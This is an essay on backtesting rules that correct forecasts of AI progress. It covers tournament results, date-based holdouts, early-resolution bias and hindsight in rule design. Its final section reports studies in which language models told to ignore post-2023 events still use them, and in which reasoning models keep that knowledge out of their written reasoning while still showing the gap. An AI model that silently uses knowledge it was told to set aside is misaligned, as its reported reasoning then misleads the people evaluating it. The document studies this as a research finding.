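The XPT gathered 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, most of them on subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. For four AI outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
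| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters probably never stated these figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles on the tournament's hardware questions. If they answered the benchmark questions the same way, the probabilities have to come from a curve drawn through those points, and such a curve gives zero probability to any single exact score. The figures therefore make most sense as the probability of a score at least as high as the one reached. For the Olympiad, the equivalent is the probability of a gold medal by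 2025.

Other details fit this reading. Steinhardt reported that the domain experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. A figure of 21.4% would put the actual score between the median and the 95th percentile. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave about even odds that the MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a figure of 7.2% puts the result just below that percentile.

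If so, 9.7% should be compared with 50%, the average for a calibrated forecaster, whose percentiles are spread evenly. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But all four outcomes came from the same few years of progress in language models, so the tournament provides closer to one or two observations than four, and the evidence is weaker than those odds imply. The experts' result in particular could be bad luck.

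The expert column is also based on very few people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports five AI domain experts, against 27 to 32 superforecasters, for the tournament's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that general AI exists.

Some participants had already tried to correct for past errors. In the first round of forecasts, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. They had missed Minerva, a Google model that raised the best score from 7% to 50% in the summer of 2022, and they later revised their forecasts sharply upwards. *AI forecasting two years in* quotes one participant who cited the Hypermind crowd's miss on MATH and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The final forecasts were still too low. A tester who fits a rule to them is measuring the bias that remained after forecasters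 had begun to adjust, which is smaller than their original bias.

On climate technology both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their lead on AI may therefore reflect enthusiasm for new technology as much as knowledge of the field, and a rule that trusts domain experts more would need testing on questions where technology progressed more slowly than forecast.

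Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, and slightly beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. Part of the reason is that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, and a trend is hard to beat on such questions. It may be easier to beat on benchmarks that jump by 40 points in a summer.

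### LEAP's forecasts so far

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro shows a similar gap. In a late-2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% on the benchmark's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

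Some of that miss comes from the way the question resolves. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set held only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, four models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all. On a set this small, a model that can solve a fifth of such problems can score anywhere from 10% to 30% by luck alone. The question resolves on the best result, and a good score on one quarter's problems stands even if later sets prove harder, so forecasters who estimated a typical run were bound to guess too low. These effects don't explain a miss of nearly 40 points, if Todd's figure is right, but they should reduce how much of the error a tester attributes to misjudging the technology.

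A third comparison uses METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, an achievement Todd dates to April. The record had therefore doubled before the survey closed, while the panellists had expected it to take until December to roughly double. The problem may have been an out-of-date starting point more than a wrong idea of the pace, since a stronger model was close to being measured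 when the panel made its forecasts.

Outside benchmarks, the panel was also low, though less dramatically:

- Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

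One participant selected the examples in this comparison, and its timing makes forecasts that were too low easier to find. A forecast of the best score at the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as a higher score appears, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Four of the five misses above are on questions that were still open when the outcome passed the forecast. Any LEAP forecasts that are too high will show up only later, as happened with the date questions on Metaculus. The institute has commented on individual questions, writing that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. It hopes to use such questions to find out which panellists are most accurate.

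Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow, and each matches a different correction rule. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Averaging those forecasts with the new trend would have reduced the error. Todd also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a log scale as a rise from 10% to 20%. A logit shift addresses this mistake. Todd reports having corrected both errors by the end of 2025, so a rule fitted to the earlier forecasts would have raised the later ones a second time.

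### The mathematics milestone forecast for 2054

The largest error in the record is about timing. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the behaviour of fluids. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

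The signed error is about 28 years. A time rescaling would need $k$ of about 17 to bring the median forward from 2054 to September 2026. The factor of 1.5 that Levermore tried on the 2016 survey would have moved it only to the mid-2040s. No rule fitted to earlier surveys would have called for a factor of 17, and applying that factor to the survey's other milestones would put almost all of them within a few years. Commentators also picked out this milestone because the miss was so large. One question chosen that way can show that survey medians are sometimes far too late, but it can't be used to estimate $k$.

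Other forecasters answered similar questions with more cautious wording or shorter timelines, and the size of their errors depends on that wording. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) asked experts whether AI would solve *or substantially assist in solving* a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, while the top quarter of experts gave it at least 50% by 2030. Todd, who sat on the same panel, gave it 7% by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's proof meets the LEAP wording, the signed error on the panel's 2027 forecast is +0.9.

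Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter criteria. The AI system must operate independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the proof. In June 2026 the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. OpenAI's proof does not count until a journal has published it, so the same proof gives an error of 28 years on one question and none so far on another. Coding all three questions as "AI solves a Millennium problem" would mean making up data for at least one of them.

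### Question type, forecaster and period

Benchmark scores are the only kind of question on which forecasters have repeatedly been too low, from the Hypermind crowd in 2021 to the LEAP panel in 2025. These misses cluster around the arrival of new kinds of models, such as Minerva in 2022, and forecasts made between those arrivals were often fine. On economic questions, the direction of the errors has changed. Prieto's crowd slightly overestimated economic indicators up to 2023, while LEAP's superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2026. A single rule for economic questions would combine different indicators, since AI companies' revenue follows the technology more closely than the share prices of large technology firms do.

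Superforecasters also expected much slower AI progress than domain experts did in 2022, but by spring 2026 their expectations matched the experts' or were slightly faster. The median superforecaster expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. Among panellists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their rating by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and experts by 0.20. A correction fitted to superforecasters in 2022 would therefore correct a group whose views have since changed more than any other's on the panel. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, have tended to expect progress too soon. Todd estimates that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months.

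The period in which a forecast was made matters most. On the logit scale, the Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH was too low by 1.94. Three years later, respondents to the AI Digest survey were too high on SWE-bench Verified by 0.54. The LEAP experts of late 2025 were too low on LiveCodeBench Pro by at least 1.1. Correcting each forecast by the previous error would have made it worse. Adding 1.94 would have raised the survey's 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified to 98%, and subtracting 0.54 would have cut the LEAP experts' 14% forecast to 9%, when the result was at least 33%. These are single questions from different groups, and an average over many questions would swing less. But no group in the record answered the same kind of question in all three periods, so the swings could come from the forecasters, the benchmarks or the pace of AI, and the existing data are not enough to tell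 which.

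## Holding out questions by time

Forecasters' errors on AI have changed direction from one period to the next, so a backtest has to fit the correction rule using only information available on one date, then test it on later forecasts. If a random fifth of the resolved questions were held out instead, the rule could end up correcting a 2021 forecast with information from 2023.

A random split can also put questions with the same cause on both sides of the split. In June 2023 the best scores on MATH and MMLU both came from GPT-4, the MATH score from a version with extra training on mathematics. If the shuffle puts the MATH question in the training set and the MMLU question in the test set, the fitted rule already reflects the arrival of a much stronger model. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) describes the same fault in forecasting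 models that train on thousands of data series. A model trained on the German stock index's fall in the COVID-19 crash can reproduce the shape of that crash for the American S&P 500, even if the S&P 500 was not in its training data.

Shuffling data before splitting it can make forecasts appear skilful when there is nothing to predict. In *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Li (2026) ran five-fold cross-validation, which holds back each fifth of the data in turn, on pure noise. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.32 when the data were shuffled and 0.004 when each fifth was an unbroken stretch of time. Both versions trained on the same amount of data from the future, so the false skill came from how close in time the training data lay to the test data. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports a milder effect in neural networks. Ten-fold cross-validation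 was the most vulnerable to leakage of the methods compared, and leakage distorted the measured error by more than 20% in some set-ups.

Unbroken blocks with a buffer on either side of the test period are good enough, as Li's result might suggest, if the process stays the same and the only problem is correlation between observations close in time. A buffer can't help when the process itself changes, and AI forecasters change because they read about their past misses and adjust. A rule for correcting 2022 forecasts that is fitted to 2024 forecasts therefore relies on data from forecasters who have since adjusted.

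### The dates of a question

Metaculus gives each question an open date, when people can start forecasting, a closing date, when they have to stop, and a resolution date, when the site expects to settle it. A tester needs two more dates, the day of the particular forecast and the day the answer actually became available. If $r_i$ is the day the answer to question $i$ became available, a rule applied on day $D$ may use only the questions with

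$$r_i < D.$$

Here $D$ is the day someone makes the forecast that the rule will correct. Sorting the questions by when they resolved is an easy mistake. In August 2021 the Hypermind crowd also forecast the best MATH score for June 2023, at 21%. If a tester trains on the 2022 question and tests on this one, the shift of +1.94 from the 2022 miss raises the forecast from 21% to 65%. The actual score was 69.6%, so the rule seems to have cut the miss from 49 points to five.

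Nobody could have made this correction, because the 21% forecast dates from ten months before the 2022 question resolved, and the best score was already 50.3% by the time the shift was known. The forecast available to correct in July 2022 was the crowd's new one, 64.1%. The same shift raises that to 92.5%, which is 23 points too high.

The dates in a downloaded record need checking too. According to Metaculus, the listed resolution date is often approximate. Its moderators can also move a question's closing time to an earlier point, when the answer was still uncertain. If the record keeps only the new closing time, a tester who takes the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life will pick earlier forecasts for questions whose events happened early. Taking the forecast a fixed number of days after opening avoids this.

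Resolutions can also come late. Dillon's July 2021 review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, mentions a question writer who planned to resolve up to 40 overdue AI questions within weeks. Eighteen months later, this hadn't happened. A tester who relies on official resolutions should date each one by the day the site recorded it, because nobody fitting a correction before then would have had it.

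### The rolling-origin test

One split by date wastes most of a small record, because it tests the rule from a single starting point. A rolling-origin test repeats the split at a series of dates. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) describes the standard version for sales data, in which the last day of the training period, called the origin, moves forward by a fixed step after each round of forecasts. For AI questions the procedure is:

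1. List every question with its forecast, the date of the forecast, its scheduled resolution date and its actual one. Keep the questions that are still open.
2. Choose a first origin $D$, by which enough questions have resolved to fit the rule, and a step, such as six months.
3. Fit the rule on the questions that resolved before $D$, leaving out any that were not due by then.
4. Freeze the rule and apply it to the forecasts that people made between $D$ and the next origin.
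5. Move $D$ forward by one step, add the questions that have come due and resolved since, and refit.
6. Once the corrected forecasts have come due, score them and the baseline on the same questions.

Step 3 leaves a gap between the training forecasts and the test forecasts that is as long as the forecasting horizon. If a crowd makes one-year forecasts every month, a rule applied in July 2024 can be trained only on forecasts made before July 2023, because later ones have not resolved. With a five-year horizon, a rule applied in July 2026 could be trained only on forecasts made before July 2021, which predate the Hypermind contest. Mixing horizons hides the gap but doesn't remove it, because nearly all the recent forecasts that have already resolved will be short-range.

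Li works out what the gap costs. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the record in the smallest training set and $\beta$ the share that serves as test data at some point. For a record of length $T$ and a horizon $H$, any test that trains only on the past must satisfy

$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 - \frac{H}{T}.$$

With five years of forecasts and a one-year horizon, the first fit and the tests can together cover at most 80% of the record. If the first fit needs 40%, the tests can cover at most another 40%. With a two-year horizon, the tests can cover at most 20%.

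Rolling the origin has the same limit but uses the data better. If we ignore the gap, a single split down the middle trains on half the record. Splitting the second half into five blocks and refitting on all earlier questions before each block trains on 70% of the record on average and tests on the same questions. Li proves that no method that trains only on the past can beat this expanding version on both the training share and the test share at once. Dropping the oldest questions from the training set makes the rule more current, but few AI records have enough questions to allow it.

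### The trap of early resolution

A test that follows all these dates can still show a bias where none exists. Questions about when something will happen cause this, because the ones whose events happen early are resolved first.

Suppose forecasters consider 100 independent milestones and give each one the same exponential distribution with a median of five years. Suppose also that they are exactly right. The chance that a milestone has happened within $t$ years is then

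$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/5}.$$

After three years this is $1 - 2^{-0.6} = 0.34$, so about 34 of the milestones have happened. All of them came before their median forecasts, since five years haven't passed yet. Their average wait was 1.4 years, so the average signed error is +3.6 years. The forecasts are perfect, but a tester who looks only at the resolved questions will conclude that the forecasters badly underestimated progress. That sample leaves out the other 66 milestones, about 50 of which will take longer than five years.

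The percentiles of the outcomes give the same false alarm. For all 100 milestones they will eventually spread evenly from 0 to 1, but for the 34 they spread evenly from 0 to 0.34. A time rescaling fitted to the 34 would divide the forecast median of 5 years by their median wait of 1.35 years, which gives $k = 3.7$. The error shrinks slowly as the years pass:

| Years since the forecast | Milestones that have happened | Their median wait in years | Apparent $k$ (the true value is 1) |
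|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 34 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 75 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 94 | 4.6 | 1.1 |

Even after ten years, twice the median, the resolved milestones would support the factor of 1.5 that Levermore tried on the 2016 survey.

Holding out later questions does not make the backtest reliable, because the test set, like the training set, includes only milestones that arrived. The forecasters gave each of 100 milestones a 34% chance of arriving within three years, and 34 did. On those 34, the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.44, and the rule with $k = 3.7$ raises the probability to 79% and improves the score to 0.05. On all 100 milestones, the rule worsens the score from 0.22 to 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

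*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows the effect in a simulation and in real data. The simulation has 100,000 events and a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each. At every date before the last deadline, the events that have resolved so far happened more often than the forecaster predicted. The mismatch disappears only when all the deadlines have passed.

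The real data were all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 had a later deadline, such as a question on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, which is a lot for 1.7% of the questions. Collections of AI questions often contain a much larger share of long-range questions.

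### Scoring every question at a common date

Lehmann's remedy is to keep only the questions whose scheduled resolution date has passed, whether or not they resolved early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for tests of AI forecasters. The rule requires little waiting when most deadlines are short, but for a set of open-ended milestones it would mean waiting decades.

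When the forecast is a distribution over dates, the tester can keep every question by choosing a common cut-off date $C$. For each question, the tester takes the forecast probability that the event would happen by $C$ and checks whether it did. An event that hasn't happened by $C$ counts as a "no". This outcome is known even if the event's date isn't, so a rule applied on any day after $C$ may use it. In the example, the forecasts imply 34 arrivals within three years, 34 milestones arrive, and the average signed error is zero.

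The same idea works for fitting $k$. With exponential forecasts, the estimated arrival rate is the number of arrivals divided by the total waiting time so far, including for milestones that haven't arrived yet. That is $34 / (34 \times 1.4 + 66 \times 3)$, or 0.138 a year, which corresponds to a median of five years and $k = 1$.

A test with a single cut-off doesn't take into account when, before $C$, an event took place. The CRPS can use that information if the tester stops adding up squared errors at the cut-off. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, use this version and add up the errors from the date of the forecast to the end of a fixed window. For a milestone that hasn't arrived, the score is the integral of $F(t)^2$ over the window. In the example, with a three-year window, the correct forecasts score 0.42 years on average and the forecasts with $k =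 3.7$ score 0.75, so the tester can reject the false correction.

Dillon's review applied a common cut-off to the 41 date questions on Metaculus. Seven had resolved by then, nearly all of them early. The crowd's distributions for all 41 imply between 5.75 and 16 resolutions by the cut-off. Seven is near the bottom of that range, so there is no sign in the full set that the crowd underestimated the pace. The evidence that it overestimated the pace is also thin, since comments on one of the overdue questions argued that it should already have resolved.

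Some forecasts give only a single probability for a distant deadline. Lehmann cites a 2008 report that gave the chance of large earthquakes in California over 30 years. Such a forecast can be scored early by assuming that the risk is the same every year, so that a 30% chance within ten years becomes a 10% chance within three. This assumption is doubtful for AI milestones, because most of them probably become more likely each year as the technology improves. The true forecast for the first three years would then be below 10%, and using 10% would make the forecaster look too optimistic about progress. Asking for several deadlines, as the LEAP panel does, avoids this assumption.

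A common cut-off date removes an apparent bias, but forecasts of unscheduled events may also have a real one. Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so a forecaster who prefers to get points sooner gains by overstating the chance that an event will happen early. Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 questions that had a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They kept only questions that must have had an answer by August 2024. Of the events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% happened in the fixed-date group and 17.1% in the other.

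The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann weighted the two groups to have the same mix of topics and compared each of 202 forecasters with themselves. The weighting matters because technology questions are more common in the second group, so general over-optimism about technology could otherwise explain part of the gap. A correction rule may therefore need different shifts for "will any model pass 90% before 2028?" and "what will the best score be on June 30?" Moving 25% to 17.1% takes a shift of about −0.5 logits, while the benchmark misses suggest a correction in the opposite direction.

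### The 2022 miss applied to the 2023 questions

The Hypermind and Steinhardt forecasts allow a small backtest that satisfies the condition on dates. The four questions that Steinhardt had commissioned for June 2022 give the training errors:

| Benchmark | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score, June 2022 | Logit shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 |
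| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |

The test forecasts are for June 2023, and all were made after the training questions had resolved. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gave medians of 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU on July 17, 2022, and recorded the Hypermind medians at the time as 64.1% and 72.5%. The next table applies the MATH shift of +1.94 to each forecast and includes the outcomes from *AI forecasting two years in*.

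| Forecast for June 2023 | Median | After the shift | Outcome | Signed error before | Signed error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MMLU | 72.5% | 94.8% | 86.4% | +13.9 | −8.4 |
| Hypermind, MATH | 64.1% | 92.5% | 69.6% | +5.5 | −22.9 |
| Steinhardt, MMLU | 82% | 96.9% | 86.4% | +4.4 | −10.5 |
| Steinhardt, MATH | 73% | 95.0% | 69.6% | −3.4 | −25.4 |

Measured in percentage points, the shift improves only one of the four forecasts, the Hypermind crowd's for MMLU, which goes from 13.9 points too low to 8.4 points too high. In logits, even that forecast gets worse, with the miss growing from 0.88 to 1.06. Steinhardt's MATH forecast was already 3.4 points too high, and the shift makes it 25 points too high. The average miss across the four forecasts rises from 6.8 points to 16.8.

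The rule fails because the 2021 miss on MATH came from an unusual jump, and Steinhardt had not assumed it would repeat. Extending the trend since March 2021 in a straight line would have given 85% for June 2023. He expected progress to slow to about 60% of that pace, as it had on other benchmarks after a sudden improvement, which gave 71%. He then moved to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. He had also listed his past underestimates as a reason to go higher, so his forecast already included part of any correction.

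The forecast that the shift did help, Hypermind's median for MMLU a year later, was obviously too low. Google's Minerva was much better than the record-holder, Chinchilla, on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU, and Steinhardt calculated that combining the two would already give 74.2%, which was higher than the median. A reader of his 2023 review asked whether Hypermind's figures still included forecasts from the year before that nobody had updated. A tester would need the date of each forecast to check. If the figures did include them, the rule was partly correcting old forecasts.

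The smaller MMLU shift of +0.44 reduces the average miss on the same four forecasts from 6.8 points to 5.6, and the average shift over all four 2022 benchmarks, +0.58, reduces it to 6.6. The correction therefore looks harmful at +1.94, helpful at +0.44 and of little use at +0.58, and someone fitting the rule in July 2022 could not have known which shift was best. The four test forecasts also concern only two outcomes, both from GPT-4.

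The MATH shift also depended on a single day. Google released Minerva's 50.3% score on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted for the question. If Google had released it a day later, the question would have resolved at about 7%, below the 12.7% forecast, and the fitted shift would have been −0.66 instead of +1.94.

The tester would refit the shift at the next origin, in July 2023. The Hypermind crowd's new MATH forecast had been too low by only 0.25 logits, so averaging the crowd's two MATH errors would have cut the shift from 1.94 to 1.09 logits.

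## How hindsight enters the design of a rule

The shift fitted to the 2022 miss on MATH meets every condition on dates because it uses only data from before the test forecasts. But those conditions restrict only the data that set the size of the shift. The designer, who in 2026 knows that AI moved fast, has already decided to raise forecasts, focus on benchmark scores, use certain forecasters and start the record in a certain year. The designer also chose the scale for measuring errors, and that choice alone determined whether the shift improved the Hypermind crowd's 2023 forecast for MMLU.

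### Choosing the direction

In July 2021 the evidence favoured lowering forecasts of AI progress. Dillon's review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, had found weak signs that the Metaculus crowd expected too much. A designer who took its results on yes-or-no questions at face value would have roughly halved the odds of every forecast. That correction would have lowered the Hypermind crowd's 12.7% forecast for MATH, made the following month, to 6.8%, and the best score turned out to be 50.3%. A more cautious designer would have made no correction, but nobody working from that review would have proposed raising the forecasts.

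Knowing the sign of the average error gives a designer a large advantage. Suppose the average signed error in the test period is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5 logits. Shifting the forecasts by 0.5 logits in the right direction lowers the average squared error by 0.25, and shifting them in the wrong direction raises it by 0.75. A designer who knows the sign lowers the error by 0.25 every time, while one who has to guess raises it by 0.25 on average. The first designer's backtest will show an improvement that nobody could have counted on beforehand.

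The designer can reduce the advantage of hindsight by letting the training questions determine whether the rule raises or lowers forecasts. A time rescaling that permits only values of $k$ above 1 fixes the direction of the correction in advance, however carefully the tester splits the dates.

### Choosing the category

Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks, but his 2023 review, *AI forecasting two years in*, evaluates only the two he considered most notable, MATH and MMLU. The average logit shift that the 2022 forecasts needed was +0.58 over all four benchmarks and +1.19 over those two. There are good reasons to care more about MATH and MMLU, but one of those reasons is models' rapid progress on them, which also makes the needed correction larger. Keeping only the benchmarks that people still discuss roughly doubles the correction, even with the same formula.

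Prieto faced the same problem, having found the bias on benchmarks in the Metaculus tournament only after splitting its questions by category. In the comments, Peter Muehlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, asked how much of this was a statistical artefact and how much was a persistent bias. He also asked for the probability that the crowd would be too low again on a comparable number of new benchmark questions.

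Prieto was about 80% confident that the crowd had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but did not assume that this would continue, because forecasters might have learned or AI progress might slow down. Prieto wouldn't bet on a slowdown but expected that some learning had already happened, adding that "it has certainly happened to me". Prieto gave no probability that the crowd would also underestimate progress on the new questions. A correction rule needs that number, because a real bias in the old data may not help correct new forecasts.

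Prieto also gave less weight to the errors in the other direction. The biggest misses on computing power came from a jump in GPU prices, which Prieto attributed to two temporary causes, supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. This explanation is plausible, but it only became available afterwards, and excusing one-off events in a single category biases the rule. One-off events also affect benchmarks, as when Google released Minerva on the last day that counted for Steinhardt's 2022 question. Prieto considered this possibility for the tournament's largest misses and judged that none came from a paper published just before the deadline.

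Metaculus then opened a public question, which Muehlbacher announced in the same thread, on how much its crowd would continue to underestimate benchmark progress. A result of 0.5 would mean no bias, and a higher one would mean continued underestimation. A lower one would mean that the crowd had become too optimistic, for example "by overreacting to this post". This is a much better test than another look at the old data, because Metaculus fixed the category, the crowd and the measure of bias before the outcomes were known. Muehlbacher also reminded forecasters to update their benchmark forecasts if they expected a result far from 0.5. Anyone who did so helped to remove the bias that the question was meant to measure.

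Evidence from other forecasters is mixed. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey was mostly "on the money" about benchmarks for AI research in 2025, but the LEAP panel's forecasts from later that year were too low.

### Choosing the forecasters and the starting date

After the first round of his forecasts, Steinhardt had the impression that experts had underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters had. A year later he found the reverse: experts in the XPT had done better than the superforecasters. He suggested that experts who register a forecast may be better than the rest, and that people put more effort into a formal forecast with a little money at stake than into the hallway conversations behind his earlier impression. Someone designing a correction would therefore have corrected experts the most in July 2022 and superforecasters the most in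 July 2023. Anyone who writes a separate rule for each group today already knows about this reversal.

Whether a rule appears to work can also depend on whose forecasts it is tested on. Doubling the odds of the Hypermind crowd's 72.5% forecast for MMLU raises it to 84%, which cuts the miss from 13.9 points to 2.3. Steinhardt's own forecast for the same date was 82%, and doubling its odds moves it from 4.4 points too low to 3.7 points too high. The rule would look very successful if it were tested only on the Hypermind crowd. A designer could have picked that crowd without hindsight, since Steinhardt had already written in July 2022 that its figure seemed too low. But he was criticizing one forecast, which would not have been enough to support a general rule for correcting the crowd.

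Moving the start of the record has a similar effect. Over the 2021 and 2022 rounds, the Hypermind crowd's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were on average 0.88 logits too low. Leaving out the 2021 round reduces this to 0.57. Starting instead with the 34 questions Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 adds a period in which Prieto found no bias.

A designer can usually find a respectable argument for any starting date. Prieto noted that most of the tournament's questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a time that "felt qualitatively different" from mid-2023. A designer could cite that difference to discard all earlier data. But nobody knew in 2021 that late 2022 would be a turning point, so a rule that starts there could not have existed at the time. A standing policy, such as always using the last three years of resolved questions, avoids this problem as long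 as the designer doesn't choose three years by testing several lengths.

### Changing questions after the fact

Resolution criteria leave room for judgment, and people often make those judgments after they know the result. The best MATH score for June 2023 was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also described a method that improved performance by about 10%, but Steinhardt excluded that version because it used training data that the question did not allow. Soon afterwards, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. A commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* asked whether that score counted.

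Another commenter replied that a note on a similar Metaculus question had ruled out calculators since early 2022. With a calculator, a program can try a thousand possible answers to some competition problems, so those problems no longer test problem-solving. The commenter conceded that Steinhardt's own question might not include the restriction. The 84.3% result came too late for the June 2023 deadline, but the ruling mattered for questions that were still open. The two scores differ by 0.85 logits, a larger shift than a typical correction, which would double the odds.

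Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. Dillon mentions a question where someone had met the technical conditions but had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required. In other cases a score had not improved, apparently because nobody had tried. A tester who wants to know what AI could do may feel entitled to mark these as "yes". If the crowd's probabilities were right, the chance of a count of developments as low as the one observed would be about 2.5%. Changing two answers to "yes" would raise the count, and the chance of one that low would be about 8%. This would remove most of the evidence that the crowd expected too much.

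The safest course is to keep each official resolution, even a silly one, and list the disputed questions separately so that a tester can run the backtest with and without them. This doesn't help with questions that nobody has resolved, such as the overdue ones in Dillon's review, because anyone who resolves them now will know what happened in the following five years.

### Language models that already know the outcome

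The record of AI forecasts is short, but using a language model to compensate brings in more hindsight. This happens whether a designer asks the model to propose a correction rule or to generate hundreds of extra "past" forecasts by answering old questions as though it were still 2021. The training data of a 2026 model include the miss on MATH, reviews of that miss and years of commentary on underestimated progress. If a designer asks such a model for the best rule a forecaster could have written in 2021, it will probably propose one that raises forecasts.

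Telling a model to ignore later events does not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 resolved Metaculus questions. About 200 had resolved before the models' earliest knowledge cutoff (the date at which a model's training data stop), and the rest after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap.

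The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the newer questions were only slightly harder. The instruction worked better on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, than on politics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder for models to set aside. AI milestones such as the release of GPT-4 were also heavily reported, so the instruction's effect on them may be closer to its effect on elections than on company results.

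Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. Models trained specifically to reason kept later information out of their written reasoning 98.8% of the time, yet they showed a larger gap than the other models.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, dispute the usual way of measuring temporal leakage by comparing scores before and after a model's cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no answer could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, with gaps in the Brier score of up to 0.061. A model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from remembered answers, no matter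 how many questions the tester adds.

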